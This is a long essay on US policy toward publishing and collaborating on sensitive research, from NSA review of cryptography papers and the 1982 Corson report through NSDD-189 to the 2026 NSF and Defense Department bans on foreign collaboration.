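The NSA asked for very few changes. In 1982, Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted so far. The agency thought two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases it reached a solution that satisfied everyone. Landau counted 35 papers, also with two problem cases, and described the changes as minor. Landau reported in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that researchers had submitted more than 500 papers by January 1988. By then the agency had stopped giving exact figures and said only that it had requested changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work at its request.

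Pierce nevertheless declared that the system had failed, quoting a 1982 book on the NSA that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The submission figures don't support that claim. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 submissions in the first year and a half would be roughly a third of it. Participation was far from universal, but it continued to grow.

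It is harder to know whether the system discouraged research, since nobody can count papers that were never written. Some computer scientists told Landau that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect. But the NSF received 10 percent more proposals in cryptology over the first two years, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. By 1988 Landau saw little of the earlier tension and thought researchers' early fears of suppression had not come true.

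An incident in 1987 showed how far relations had improved. Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing any information that an eavesdropper could reuse. They applied for an American patent, and in January the Army had the patent office impose a secrecy order, although the three had already lectured on the work in several countries. American computer scientists and a New York Times reporter telephoned contacts at the NSA, and the patent office withdrew the order within two days. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir publicly thanked it for its help behind the scenes.

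The NSA was less happy with the arrangement than these relations suggest. It disliked the precedent, and it worried about reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did. By the time its staff read a manuscript, referees already had copies, and the authors might have lectured on it. The agency's greatest fear was a "blockbuster" paper, a breakthrough that would be published and do serious damage. Voluntary review offered little protection against that, because researchers who make a breakthrough have the strongest reasons to publish. The system was more useful for keeping the agency informed since, as Landau remarked, it is much easier to follow the competition if they send you their papers.

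### Inman's warning and the conditions for voluntary review

In January 1982, a year into the trial, Inman, by then at the CIA, gave the speech in which he warned of a law and asked other fields to accept review. Scientists' organizations gave him little support. A subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors objected even to the cryptography system, which it considered one of several serious infringements of academic freedom. The Corson panel judged that the system was unlikely to suit other fields.

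Wallerstein, a consultant to that panel, explained why cryptography was unusual:

- The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and its output was small enough for one office to read.
- The NSA was technically expert and used cryptography itself, so its staff could judge what a paper would do to their work.
- Papers that would cause a problem were rare, so authors gave up little by taking part.

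Voluntary review depended on cryptography being a narrow field. Computer software, which was also on Inman's list, had far more authors, and no single agency had expertise in the whole subject. Officials reviewing software papers would have had to guess at each paper's military value, and authors would have had less reason to trust the officials' requests.

The threat of legislation also had some influence in cryptography, though it's hard to say how much. Inman's bill had already failed and the Justice Department doubted the export rules, but authors could not be sure they would never be prosecuted.

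### From papers to software

Cryptography itself eventually stopped meeting these conditions. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review system "fell apart" after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Banks, software companies and telephone makers now needed it for products they sold, and reviewing academic papers could not control what those companies built.

The argument therefore moved to exports of encryption software, which the government still treated as a munition. Companies wanted to sell the same product at home and abroad, while officials feared losing access to foreign communications. In 1993 the White House tried another voluntary approach, a plan for telephone encryption in which the government would keep copies of the keys. ACM (1994) quotes officials as saying that the plan would protect privacy while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement".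 Three years later a National Research Council panel concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) that export controls on encryption should be looser.

At the end of 1996 the government moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The move helped companies less than they had hoped. In *1997 Congressional Hearings* (US Congress, 1997), a witness from Qualcomm, a maker of wireless equipment, complained that State had held one of the company's applications for 42 days and returned it without a decision, and that it had then waited another 42 days at Commerce.

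Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to post its source code, the human-readable form of a program, on the internet. The State Department told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal district judge ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

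In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled, by two votes to one, against the Commerce Department's version of the encryption export rules. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse an export license almost at will, without prompt court review. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do on a computer, not the ideas in it. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the decision never became binding precedent.

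The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online without waiting for approval, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address.

Inman has since said that the damage was smaller than he had feared, because encryption spread slowly and foreign users encrypted less traffic than the agency had projected. Hellman added that people who did use strong encryption often made mistakes that left their messages easy to read. Both accounts are participants' recollections, and the intelligence records that could confirm them remain largely secret. Inman also changed his mind about what the agency should have wanted. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter,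 he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly the academics could get their systems into use.

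## The Corson report of 1982

Cryptographers had an agreement with the one agency that worried about their papers, but scientists in other fields had no such arrangement. From 1980 the government used export rules and visa conditions to control their conferences and foreign visitors. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, proposed a general rule that the government should leave university research unrestricted unless it met four criteria. If research met them, the government should either classify it or restrict it only lightly.

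### The incidents of 1980 to 1982

The Commerce Department's warning reached the organizers of the bubble memory conference five days before the February 1980 meeting, according to Physics Today. The department exempted open meetings, but counted a meeting as open only if anyone could attend and the material had appeared or would appear in the open literature. That fall, FBI agents questioned two organizers of the American Vacuum Society's national symposium to find out whether it qualified as open. The society happened to be publishing the proceedings, so the meeting went ahead.

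Officials also approached universities about individual visitors. In the fall of 1980, Physics Today reported, the Commerce Department told Cornell that an East European due to visit its electrical engineers could learn only what was already public. Cornell would need a license to discuss any research sponsored by government or industry. The university thought the rule would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation. In April 1981 the State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs sent MIT's physics department a letter of concern about a Chinese scholar there on an official exchange. By mid-1982, according to Physics Today, officials had used export rules to restrict foreign students and scholars at Stanford, MIT, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Iowa. The State Department sent its conditions on N. V. Umnov, the Soviet robotics expert, to Wisconsin, Ohio State and Auburn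 as well as Stanford, and Wallerstein reports that the two sides never found a compromise.

The five university presidents sent their protest to the secretaries of commerce, state and defense on February 27, 1981. The National Academy of Sciences' *Letter from Five University Presidents* (1982) gives the full text. They argued that under the government's new reading of the rules, professors could not lecture on the listed subjects with foreign students in the room or employ foreigners in their laboratories. They asked the government to stop applying the rules to unclassified university work, and suggested that the Pentagon could meanwhile do the most sensitive parts of its integrated circuit program in its own classified laboratories.

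The largest incident occurred in August 1982, when the panel was already finishing its deliberations. The night before the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) met in San Diego, its officers received a Commerce Department telegram warning that some talks might violate export rules, according to Physics Today. Government officials then came to the meeting to warn speakers in person. The National Academy of Sciences counted more than 150 withdrawn papers, about a quarter of the program. Early press reports gave lower figures, such as the more than 90 of some 500 reported in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*. Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or projects funded by the Defense Department, so the panel asked why the funding officers had not reviewed them earlier. Many of the papers later seemed likely to be cleared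 for the published proceedings, according to Corson's account of the study, *What price security?*

### The panel and its evidence

The study grew out of talks between the academy and the Defense Department in March 1982. The Defense Department helped pay for it, along with the National Science Foundation, three scientific societies and the academy itself, which used money from private foundations. The panel's instructions listed cryptology, very fast integrated circuits and artificial intelligence as fields it might examine.

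Twelve of the panel's 19 members came from universities, which gave universities a strong influence on a judgment about their own freedom. But the panel's conclusions were unanimous, and its other members included William Perry, who had led the Pentagon's task force on controlling circuit research, and Samuel Phillips, a former director of the National Security Agency.

Intelligence officials gave the panel three briefings at the secret level. Six members with the highest clearances then met officials twice more and wrote a classified memorandum. The public version of *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) found a "strong consensus" that universities and open communication were a very small part of a serious problem.

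The main numbers came from Admiral Inman of the CIA, who told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily useful technology the Soviets acquired from the West (Inman, 1982, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*). Most of the rest came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organizations. Only "a small percentage" came from direct technical exchanges between scientists and students.

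That small percentage covers contact between people. Inman gave no separate figure for scientific papers, and the intelligence services also collected from open sources, so his estimate doesn't show how much the Soviets learned from American journals. The panel had other reasons to think papers did little immediate harm. Basic results rarely have a direct military use. Soviet weapons designers were conservative, and the secrecy of their own system made it hard for them to learn what Soviet scientists had read.

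Nearly all the evidence about campuses concerned Soviet bloc visitors who abused their status as guests. They strayed from the agreed field of study, tried to get around limits on their travel, or, in one or two cases, did clearly illegal intelligence work. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to an improvement in a Soviet weapon. Some of the evidence was weak. Intelligence officers counted long hours in the library as suspicious, and Deutch and colleagues remarked that most American researchers would be suspects by that standard. A government committee that screened visits from communist countries formally reviewed about 7 percent of the proposed programs and found serious problems in a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of the total.

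Most of the documented losses were of other kinds. In microelectronics, for example, the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of Western equipment, legally and illegally, including furnaces for growing crystals, machines for etching circuits and instruments for testing the finished chips.

### Why know-how mattered more than papers

The panel distinguished among scientific theory, equipment, news about who was making progress on what, and know-how, meaning practical techniques for solving technical problems. It worried most about know-how, especially manufacturing "recipes", the steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. A competitor who understands the science can do little with it without the recipe.

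People rarely pass on know-how in papers or short conversations. A visitor learns it by working beside a mentor and a research team for a long time. By this reasoning, the government chose a poor target in San Diego, because a listener can seldom learn a manufacturing process from a conference talk, and such talks were less of a risk than a year in the right laboratory.

The panel also expected the risk on campuses to grow. University researchers were building equipment that factories could use with little change, and universities were seeking more money from industry, which drew them toward product development. Inman reported that Soviet bloc intelligence services had paid more attention to universities since the late 1970s. The panel accepted that the Soviets were trying harder but declined to forecast how much they would obtain.

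### Three categories and four criteria

The National Academy of Sciences sorted university research into three categories. It recommended that the vast majority, applied as well as basic, be free of any limits. It said the government should consider classifying research it supports if the work "demonstrably will lead to military products in a short time". It considered classification inappropriate for a small gray area of sensitive research between these two categories.

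To keep the restricted categories small, the panel recommended no limits of any kind on a university research area unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing quickly, and little time passes between a basic discovery and its application.
2. It has identifiable, direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and the research involves production techniques.
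3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries whose controls are equally secure.

A field that failed any one of the four criteria for restriction would remain open. Research on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that each bind to a particular target, was moving quickly in 1982, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. The science of aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but it was mature and changed slowly, so new results were unlikely to help the Soviets soon.

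For gray-area research, the panel allowed the government only two measures under a contract or similar agreement. The agreement could bar citizens of designated countries from taking a direct part in the government-funded project, though they could still enter the building and enroll in any course. The government could also ask a university to report restricted visitors who tried to join such work, however it was funded, but could not ask it to monitor them.

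The other permitted measure was prepublication review. Authors would send certain manuscripts to the journal and to the agency's contract officer at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to request changes but could not order them. The panel thus stopped short of the Defense Science Board's proposal of January 1982, and the university kept the right to publish. The agency was still "a powerful negotiator", as Corson acknowledged, because it could classify the research or cancel the contract.

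The panel wanted the government to use these agreements instead of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for gray-area work it funded. Researchers learn the limits from a contract before they start, and they can negotiate or decline. The government would also have to count the restrictions regularly so that policymakers could see how often officials imposed them.

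These recommendations dealt mainly with government-funded university work. The panel's instructions excluded industry's proprietary concerns, and Corson regretted that the panel had no answer for multinational companies with laboratories abroad. This gap matters for any attempt to apply the criteria to AI companies.

### The criteria applied to integrated circuits

The panel's example of a gray area was large-scale integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip. It expected some campus research to merge directly into manufacturing technology with possible military uses. Suppose in 1982 a university group with a Defense Department contract is developing a process for etching finer circuits onto silicon.

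The project easily meets the requirement of rapid development. Wallerstein wrote that researchers in microelectronics increasingly did fundamental physics alongside work on industrial recipes.

Because the circuits have both civil and military uses, research on them can be restricted only if it also involves production techniques, as work on an etching process does. A group that studies only the physics of silicon would not meet this criterion, so its work would stay open even though it is in the same field.

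The Soviet advantage is harder to judge. Soviet engineers who have etching machines but lack a good recipe could learn a great deal from someone who has run the process. But the CIA believed that the equipment and processes the Soviet bloc had already acquired could, if combined, meet all Soviet military requirements in microelectronics, so a slightly better process might add little. Officials would need evidence that this particular process would soon improve Soviet weapons, not just a general concern about microelectronics.

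They would also have to consider other countries' controls. Japan and nearly all the NATO countries coordinated their export controls with Washington through an informal group called COCOM, but the panel found that members' efforts to prevent leaks varied widely. Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to the group. If a Swiss laboratory could supply the same process without comparable controls, the American project would not meet the last criterion for restriction, and the government should leave it open.

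The government can consider restrictions if only American laboratories have the process and the other criteria are met. It would be hard to justify classifying a general manufacturing technique that is not about to become a military product, and most universities would drop a classified project. The contract can instead bar a Soviet engineer from the research team, though not from the professor's lectures. If the group submits a paper on March 1, the contract officer has until April 30 to ask for changes, such as leaving out the exact temperatures. The researchers can refuse and publish the paper as written, unless the government classifies the work.

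### Security by accomplishment

The panel contrasted "security through secrecy" with a strategy it called "security by accomplishment". The argument has five premises:

1. In the long run, American security depends more on developing new technology quickly than on keeping existing results from adversaries.
2. Scientists make faster progress when they can read, criticize and build on one another's work.
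3. Controls aimed at foreigners also impede communication among Americans, and discourage good researchers and students from entering the controlled fields.
4. Secrecy delays an adversary only for a time, because information leaks, other countries have much of the same technology, and scientists elsewhere make the same discoveries.
5. American industry and the American military can turn new science into working technology faster than the Soviet Union can.

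If these are true, the United States will usually stay further ahead by publishing, even though its adversaries read the results too. The panel accepted that some of those results would help the Soviets.

The Corson report used the atomic bomb as an example of the limits of secrecy. Using the bomb showed the world that such a weapon was possible, and trained scientists could guess its general nature from published theory. Building one was still difficult, but other governments could start their own programs knowing it could be done.

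The panel cited the transistor as an example of the benefits of openness. The free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries. This is a good example, but the panel did not compare it with a similar technology that had stayed secret. Its other historical case, wartime radar, supports less of the argument. Radar showed how much scientists could contribute to a war, but MIT's scientists worked on microwave radar during what Wallerstein calls "five years of wartime scientific silence". The government released much of MIT's radar research only afterwards, which greatly benefited industry and universities in many countries, including the Soviet Union.

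The argument depends most on the premise about speed, since both countries can read the same journal. The panel was not certain of this premise. Some people argued that the Soviets redesigned their weapons more often and so could add new technology sooner. The panel said in a footnote that it had been unable to explore the point.

The same reasoning explains why the panel allowed exceptions. If a discovery can go into production almost at once and only the United States has it, developing technology faster offers less protection. A Soviet visitor could take home something close to a finished manufacturing method. The four criteria roughly describe those cases.

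### Objections to the report

Some of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's advisers told him that a great deal of technology was flowing from universities to the Soviet Union. *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* quotes Corson as answering that "there is simply no evidence for that". But the intelligence agencies had not looked very hard. They had concentrated on larger leaks, and the interagency committee that collected cases had received its assignment only in late 1981. To measure the harm from open science, an analyst would have to follow information from an American laboratory to a Soviet institute and then into a weapon, a search that Deutch and colleagues compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

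The panel replied that officials had screened visitors from communist countries since the mid-1950s, and that every serious loss they had traced came through some other channel. This supports the conclusion that universities were a minor source compared with purchases and espionage, but the evidence, which the panel called incomplete and anecdotal, does not support a precise estimate. *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported a CIA-directed study's claim that Western hardware and documents had helped more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year in the early 1980s, but that total did not show how much came from universities.

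Another objection is that officials could not apply the criteria reliably. Words such as "significant" and "short" leave room for disagreement, and the university presidents had already said in 1981 that basic circuit research could not easily be separated from fabrication. Engineering students need experience of both. The panel conceded that it could not define the gray area precisely. It relied on researchers and contract officers to settle cases in advance, and said experience suggested that they could almost always resolve disagreements about publication.

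The report also recommended drastically shortening the Pentagon's 700-page list of critical technologies. Officials would remove, for instance, mature technologies and components that were not sensitive in themselves. Corson summarized the aim as "high walls around narrow areas", but he didn't expect a clear list soon. The criteria were probably more useful for ruling out restrictions than for deciding when to impose them. An official can easily see that monoclonal antibodies don't meet the criteria, but judging the etching process requires intelligence about Soviet factories and foreign laboratories that a contract officer is unlikely to have.

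The gray area might also grow. Corson described how an official at the Pentagon's research agency could approve a project and leave the contract to someone at an Air Force base, who might add unnecessary restrictions to avoid trouble. He suspected that some officials were already moving to restrict the Defense Department's basic research, which researchers had traditionally been free to publish.

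The panel's safeguards were the requirement to meet all four criteria, the limit on what a contract could require, and the public servants' duty to count restrictions. Corson added that senior officials should set clear policy and train contract officers. He admitted that he did not know how to solve the problem beyond that, and he offered no protection against intervention from the Pentagon itself. The safeguards had no legal force, and an agency that wanted more control could propose stricter terms, as the Defense Department did in 1984.

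## The 1985 directive that exempted fundamental research

In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The two-page directive told federal agencies that they should normally use only classification to restrict the fundamental research they funded. It is still in force and is the closest thing to a written version of the settlement. It dealt mainly with the danger that agencies would censor unclassified results. Since about 2018, the government has restricted whom funded researchers may work with while mostly leaving their results unrestricted, so it is less clear how much the directive still protects.

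### How the Pentagon gave up the gray area

Under the Corson panel's plan, an agency could ask for changes to a gray-area manuscript, but the researchers made the final decision. The contract terms that the Defense Department proposed in 1984 would have given that decision to the department's reviewers, so a doctoral student could have spent four years on an unclassified project and then been unable to publish the thesis.

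Universities saw the proposal as part of a wider trend. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice president, described the trend in a 1985 report, whose opening The Harvard Crimson published as *The introduction to the Shattuck Report on government restrictions on academic research*. He wrote that several federal departments now required prepublication review, even for research unrelated to national security, and that the government was claiming authority over cryptography and nuclear energy research it had not funded. He also cited National Academy of Sciences staff, who said officials were introducing new secrecy rules before the government had agreed on a policy. The report was a university's case for its own freedom, but the academy staff it cited had followed the issue closely since the Corson study.

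The presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford threatened to refuse research on the Pentagon's terms, and Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, sided with them. In October 1984 he issued a memorandum that made classification the only control on fundamental research the Pentagon sponsored.

That memorandum covered only one department, and extending the policy to the whole government took another year. In AIP's November 1985 editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, IBM's chief scientist Lewis Branscomb credited the White House science office with a two-year effort and the National Security Council with bringing the parties together. He also thanked Richard Perle, the Pentagon official best known for wanting tighter controls on technology. Perle's side had given up controls on gray-area research but kept classification, the export laws and a definition of fundamental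 research that excluded industrial development.

### The text, clause by clause

The White House directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) described university and federal laboratory research as a "small but significant target" of Eastern bloc intelligence. It accepted the Corson panel's finding that open science contributed little to Soviet gains, but warned that the problem might grow as universities worked more closely with industry.

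The policy covers federally funded fundamental research at "colleges, universities, and laboratories". Branscomb pointed out that the definition of fundamental research isn't tied to universities, so open work in national laboratories and even company laboratories could qualify in principle. But the rule against restrictions doesn't protect research that a company funds itself, although the First Amendment still limits what officials can do.

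Both basic and applied research count as fundamental if their results are "ordinarily" published and shared widely among scientists. The test depends on the usual publishing practice in the field, regardless of a result's importance or military use, so a study of how fuel burns in a rocket engine can qualify if engineers normally publish such studies.

The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted "for proprietary or national security reasons". This makes the definition partly circular. If universities began accepting publication limits in some field, those limits would become ordinary, and the field might eventually stop counting as fundamental. The universities' refusals in 1984 therefore protected the definition as well as the contracts in dispute.

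The directive names classification as the mechanism for control where national security requires it. This limited agencies more than the Corson panel had wanted, because the panel would have allowed contract restrictions in the gray area. Officials must now either leave a project open or classify it, unless a statute allows another restriction. The disadvantage is that without such a statute they can request a milder measure, such as a 60-day delay, but cannot require it, even if it would solve the problem.

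Agencies must decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, contract or cooperative agreement. Researchers then know the terms before they hire students or buy equipment. Agencies must also review their awards periodically for potential classification, so research that begins unclassified may be classified later.

The directive's final sentence bars restrictions on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Reporting means publication, but conduct is broader and could include the choice of who works on a project. Most of the later disagreement is about the words "conduct" and "statutes".

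### Three cases that test the definition

Suppose the Air Force funds an unclassified university study of heat-resistant alloys under a contract that lets it forbid publication. Metallurgists ordinarily publish such studies, so the work fits the directive's definition of fundamental research, and the Air Force should not have imposed the veto. According to a March 2026 legal overview on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, research generally keeps its exemption from export rules only if the researchers have not accepted publication limits for security or proprietary reasons. The university could therefore need export licenses for its foreign students because it accepted the veto. If the sponsor were a private company, the directive would not prevent the veto, because it applies only to federal agencies.

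Suppose the government funds a study of how metal coatings wear, and an industrial partner lends the team a secret recipe for one coating. The directive defines fundamental research by its results, so the study can still qualify if the team can publish its measurements and its theory of wear without the recipe. Stanford's rules work this way. If the only interesting finding is the recipe itself, the project looks like proprietary research. Some papers fall in between because they omit the coating's composition, so other scientists can read them but can't reproduce the results. The directive gives no test for how much authors may leave out, so the university and the agency have to settle that in the contract.

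Research can also become sensitive partway through a project. Suppose a mathematician with a federal grant discovers that a method for solving equations also factors large numbers quickly, which would break the RSA code. The project did not look dangerous when the agency funded it. The agency can reconsider because it must review grants periodically, and an authorized official could classify the result if it met the legal standard. Until then the mathematician may publish, and officials can only ask for a delay. Classification may also come too late, since it cannot recover drafts already sent to colleagues abroad.

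### An instruction that researchers cannot enforce

A September 27 statement (White House, 1985) described the directive as guidance to the heads of executive departments and agencies. The directive is not a statute or regulation, and it includes no penalty for agencies that ignore it and no appeal procedure for researchers. Courts generally don't let private people sue to enforce a president's internal instructions, so a professor offered funding with a clause the directive forbids has to complain to the agency or the White House, refuse the money, or find some other law that helps. Branscomb thought the National Security Council had a duty to make agencies comply.

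Any president can also withdraw or replace the directive without a vote in Congress. None has done so, but agencies can get around the directive while it remains in force. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the exception for statutes was a loophole. The cover memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies could still control unclassified information under laws Congress had passed for that purpose. According to the article, the memorandum did not mention the need for openness or for caution in using those laws.

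Some exception for statutes was unavoidable, since a president can't cancel them by directive. Its effect depended on how broadly agencies read it. A narrow reading would cover laws aimed at specific secrets, such as the Atomic Energy Act, while a broad one would add the export control laws, which officials had used against scientific conferences. Branscomb named the export control laws as the second way agencies could avoid the directive, after classification. He said attention should now turn to the Commerce Department, which was rewriting its rules on technical data. The department eventually added an exemption for fundamental research to those rules.

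### The reaffirmations

The government has confirmed the policy several times. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, wrote to Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, that NSDD-189 would remain in effect while the administration reviewed its export controls on basic research. No replacement followed, and the directive stayed in effect.

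In 2008 the Defense Department sent the military services a memorandum on the fundamental research they contracted for. The Association of American Universities published it as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. In the memorandum, the department told officials not to manage such research in ways that restricted publication or the involvement of foreign researchers. So in 2008 the department thought the policy protected who could take part in the research as well as what they could publish. A second memorandum followed in 2010.

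The department's procurement rules now cite the directive and both memoranda. A contractor can release results without the department's approval if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. This protects researchers more firmly than a presidential policy statement because it is part of their contract. But it leaves the decision to contracting officers, who Corson feared would add restrictions to avoid trouble.

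### How research security restricts partners

Research security refers to current rules on funded researchers' foreign partners, funding and affiliations. It began as a response to Chinese programs that recruited scientists, sometimes while they kept their American jobs. In July 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) warned researchers about governments that benefited from global science without upholding openness and "reciprocal collaboration". According to Social Science Space's *NSF Latest U.S. Agency to Scrutinize Foreign Role in Research* (2019), its letter and press statement never mentioned China. NSF's complaint was about fairness and hidden ties, not about American papers revealing too much.

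In January 2021, during the last week of his first term, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). Its stated aim was to keep research open while protecting "intellectual capital" and discouraging its misuse. According to Mondaq, the Biden administration kept the memorandum and told agencies to collect more information from the universities they funded and to require those universities to have research security programs.

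These were mostly duties to disclose. A professor could have a second appointment in China but had to tell the agency, which could then decide whether the tie was a problem. In 2025 NSF added a requirement to keep copies of contracts for foreign appointments and produce them on request (University of Iowa, 2025). From that October, senior researchers also had to complete security training. Universities had a separate legal duty to report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year. Hunton's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* points out that this law requires reporting but doesn't prohibit the relationships.

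Congress went further in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Section 238 barred the Defense Department from funding a university for the specific purpose of "conducting fundamental research in collaboration with" any foreign institution on the Section 1286 list or anyone employed by one. The department maintains the list under a 2019 defense law. According to Mondaq (2026), the fiscal 2026 act extended the bar, and an assistant secretary can waive it case by case if doing so serves national security. The department's notice with the latest list also rules out using a listed institution's equipment.

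The bar limits collaboration on defense-funded research but doesn't censor the results. If an American chemist wants to use a defense grant to study battery materials with a colleague at a listed university in China, the department can't fund the joint project without a waiver, even if neither chemist would see anything secret. But the American can do the same study alone and publish every result in an open journal, where the Chinese colleague can read it the day it appears.

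### The audits of 30 universities

On August 17, 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign collaborations within two weeks. Mondaq reports that each university had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed and end "problematic" partnerships, or risk its eligibility for federal research money. The audits covered ties to the 130 institutions on the Section 1286 list, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran. A July update had added prominent civilian universities to the list. The audits also covered ties to organizations connected with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese government-backed language and culture programs. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence.

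The department announced on October 19 that all 30 universities had dealt with their listed partners. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports more than 80 "termination-related actions", or roughly three per university. The department praised seven universities by name but did not publish the full list of 30.

The figure measures compliance, but it doesn't show how many of those ties involved defense-funded research, whether any had passed useful technology to a foreign military, or what the Americans had been getting in return. The department's release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), also counted "precautionary terminations" of partners that were not on the list. A university that could lose its federal research funding has good reason to drop a doubtful partner rather than find out whether the tie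 is allowed.

The administration also wants to monitor funded projects more closely. On the day it announced the audits, it released the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which lists protecting research from foreign theft and exploitation as one of its four aims. According to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*, the strategy calls for "automated research security vetting" of proposals and continuous monitoring of projects after the award. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* reports that the strategy also proposes more counterintelligence support for research centers. Vetting proposals for risky partners is compatible with open publication. Continuous monitoring could be too, if officials look at affiliations rather than findings, but agencies have yet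 to work out many of the details.

### The National Science Foundation's draft rules

The Defense Department's ban covers research with a military sponsor. NSF funds civilian science, so a similar ban would reach many researchers who have never dealt with the Pentagon. The agency announced one on July 8, 2026, in a letter titled *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It would bar the use of NSF money for research with institutions on US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. During an NSF award, senior researchers on the project also could not hold a position at a listed institution or take research money from one, even for unrelated work. These researchers and their universities would have to certify compliance when they applied.

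Until then NSF had judged such ties case by case and tried to reduce the risks, but it now concluded that this was not enough for listed institutions. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists in the policy. According to a report in *Science*, excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, the lists covered nearly all Chinese research institutions. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warned that a false certification can bring liability under the False Claims Act.

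The White House budget office had meanwhile proposed a broader rule for all federal grants. The American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* said the rule would forbid spending grant money on research, travel or data-sharing with "covered foreign countries" unless a statute or the head of the agency allowed it. Because the rule was based on countries, it would reach institutions that were on no list. In September, Congress barred the administration from advancing the budget office's and NSF's new grant rules while a temporary budget was in force, according to Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026). The delay for the budget office's rule ran through December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

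NSF published a revised draft on October 28, after receiving more than 3,000 comments on the first. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, welcomed several changes. The draft kept the ban but tied it to named lists, and it protected researchers' right to attend international conferences and take part in exchanges in which both sides share information openly. NSF also dropped language that would have anticipated the budget office's rule. On December 4, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that research organizations still warned that the restrictions could complicate compliance and discourage useful collaborations.

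Meanwhile, researchers with NSF awards made since January 22, 2026, can no longer wait 12 months before putting a journal article in the agency's public archive, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. This gives everyone earlier access to the results, including scientists at the institutions NSF wants to bar as partners.

### Does the directive still hold?

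The argument that research security leaves the directive with little force starts from the word "conduct". Choosing colleagues is part of conducting research, so a rule that forbids some colleagues restricts it. The Defense Department's own 2008 memorandum treated limits on foreign researchers as something to avoid. On this view, the government still applies NSDD-189 to publishing research but no longer to how scientists work.

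Partner rules can also affect what researchers publish, because a joint paper may never be written if the grant can't support the collaboration. In its *General Research Security Requirements*, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tells its researchers not to assume that "longstanding publication practices" will remain permissible under NSF's policy. It also advises them to ask the university before starting or continuing any international collaboration, including those with unlisted institutions.

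The bans are also much less selective than the Corson panel's gray area. The panel would have let contracts exclude citizens of designated countries from a project only if the technology met all four of its criteria. Under the current rules, once officials list an institution, the ban applies to every subject. It covers two mathematicians working on prime numbers as well as two engineers working on missile guidance, although the engineers would probably face other controls too.

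Such rules have a downside for American science. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School, who studies international collaboration, told R&D World that many studies have found that losing a collaborator does lasting harm to researchers' productivity. Those studies don't measure the effect of the 2026 bans, but they suggest that ending partnerships would make researchers less productive.

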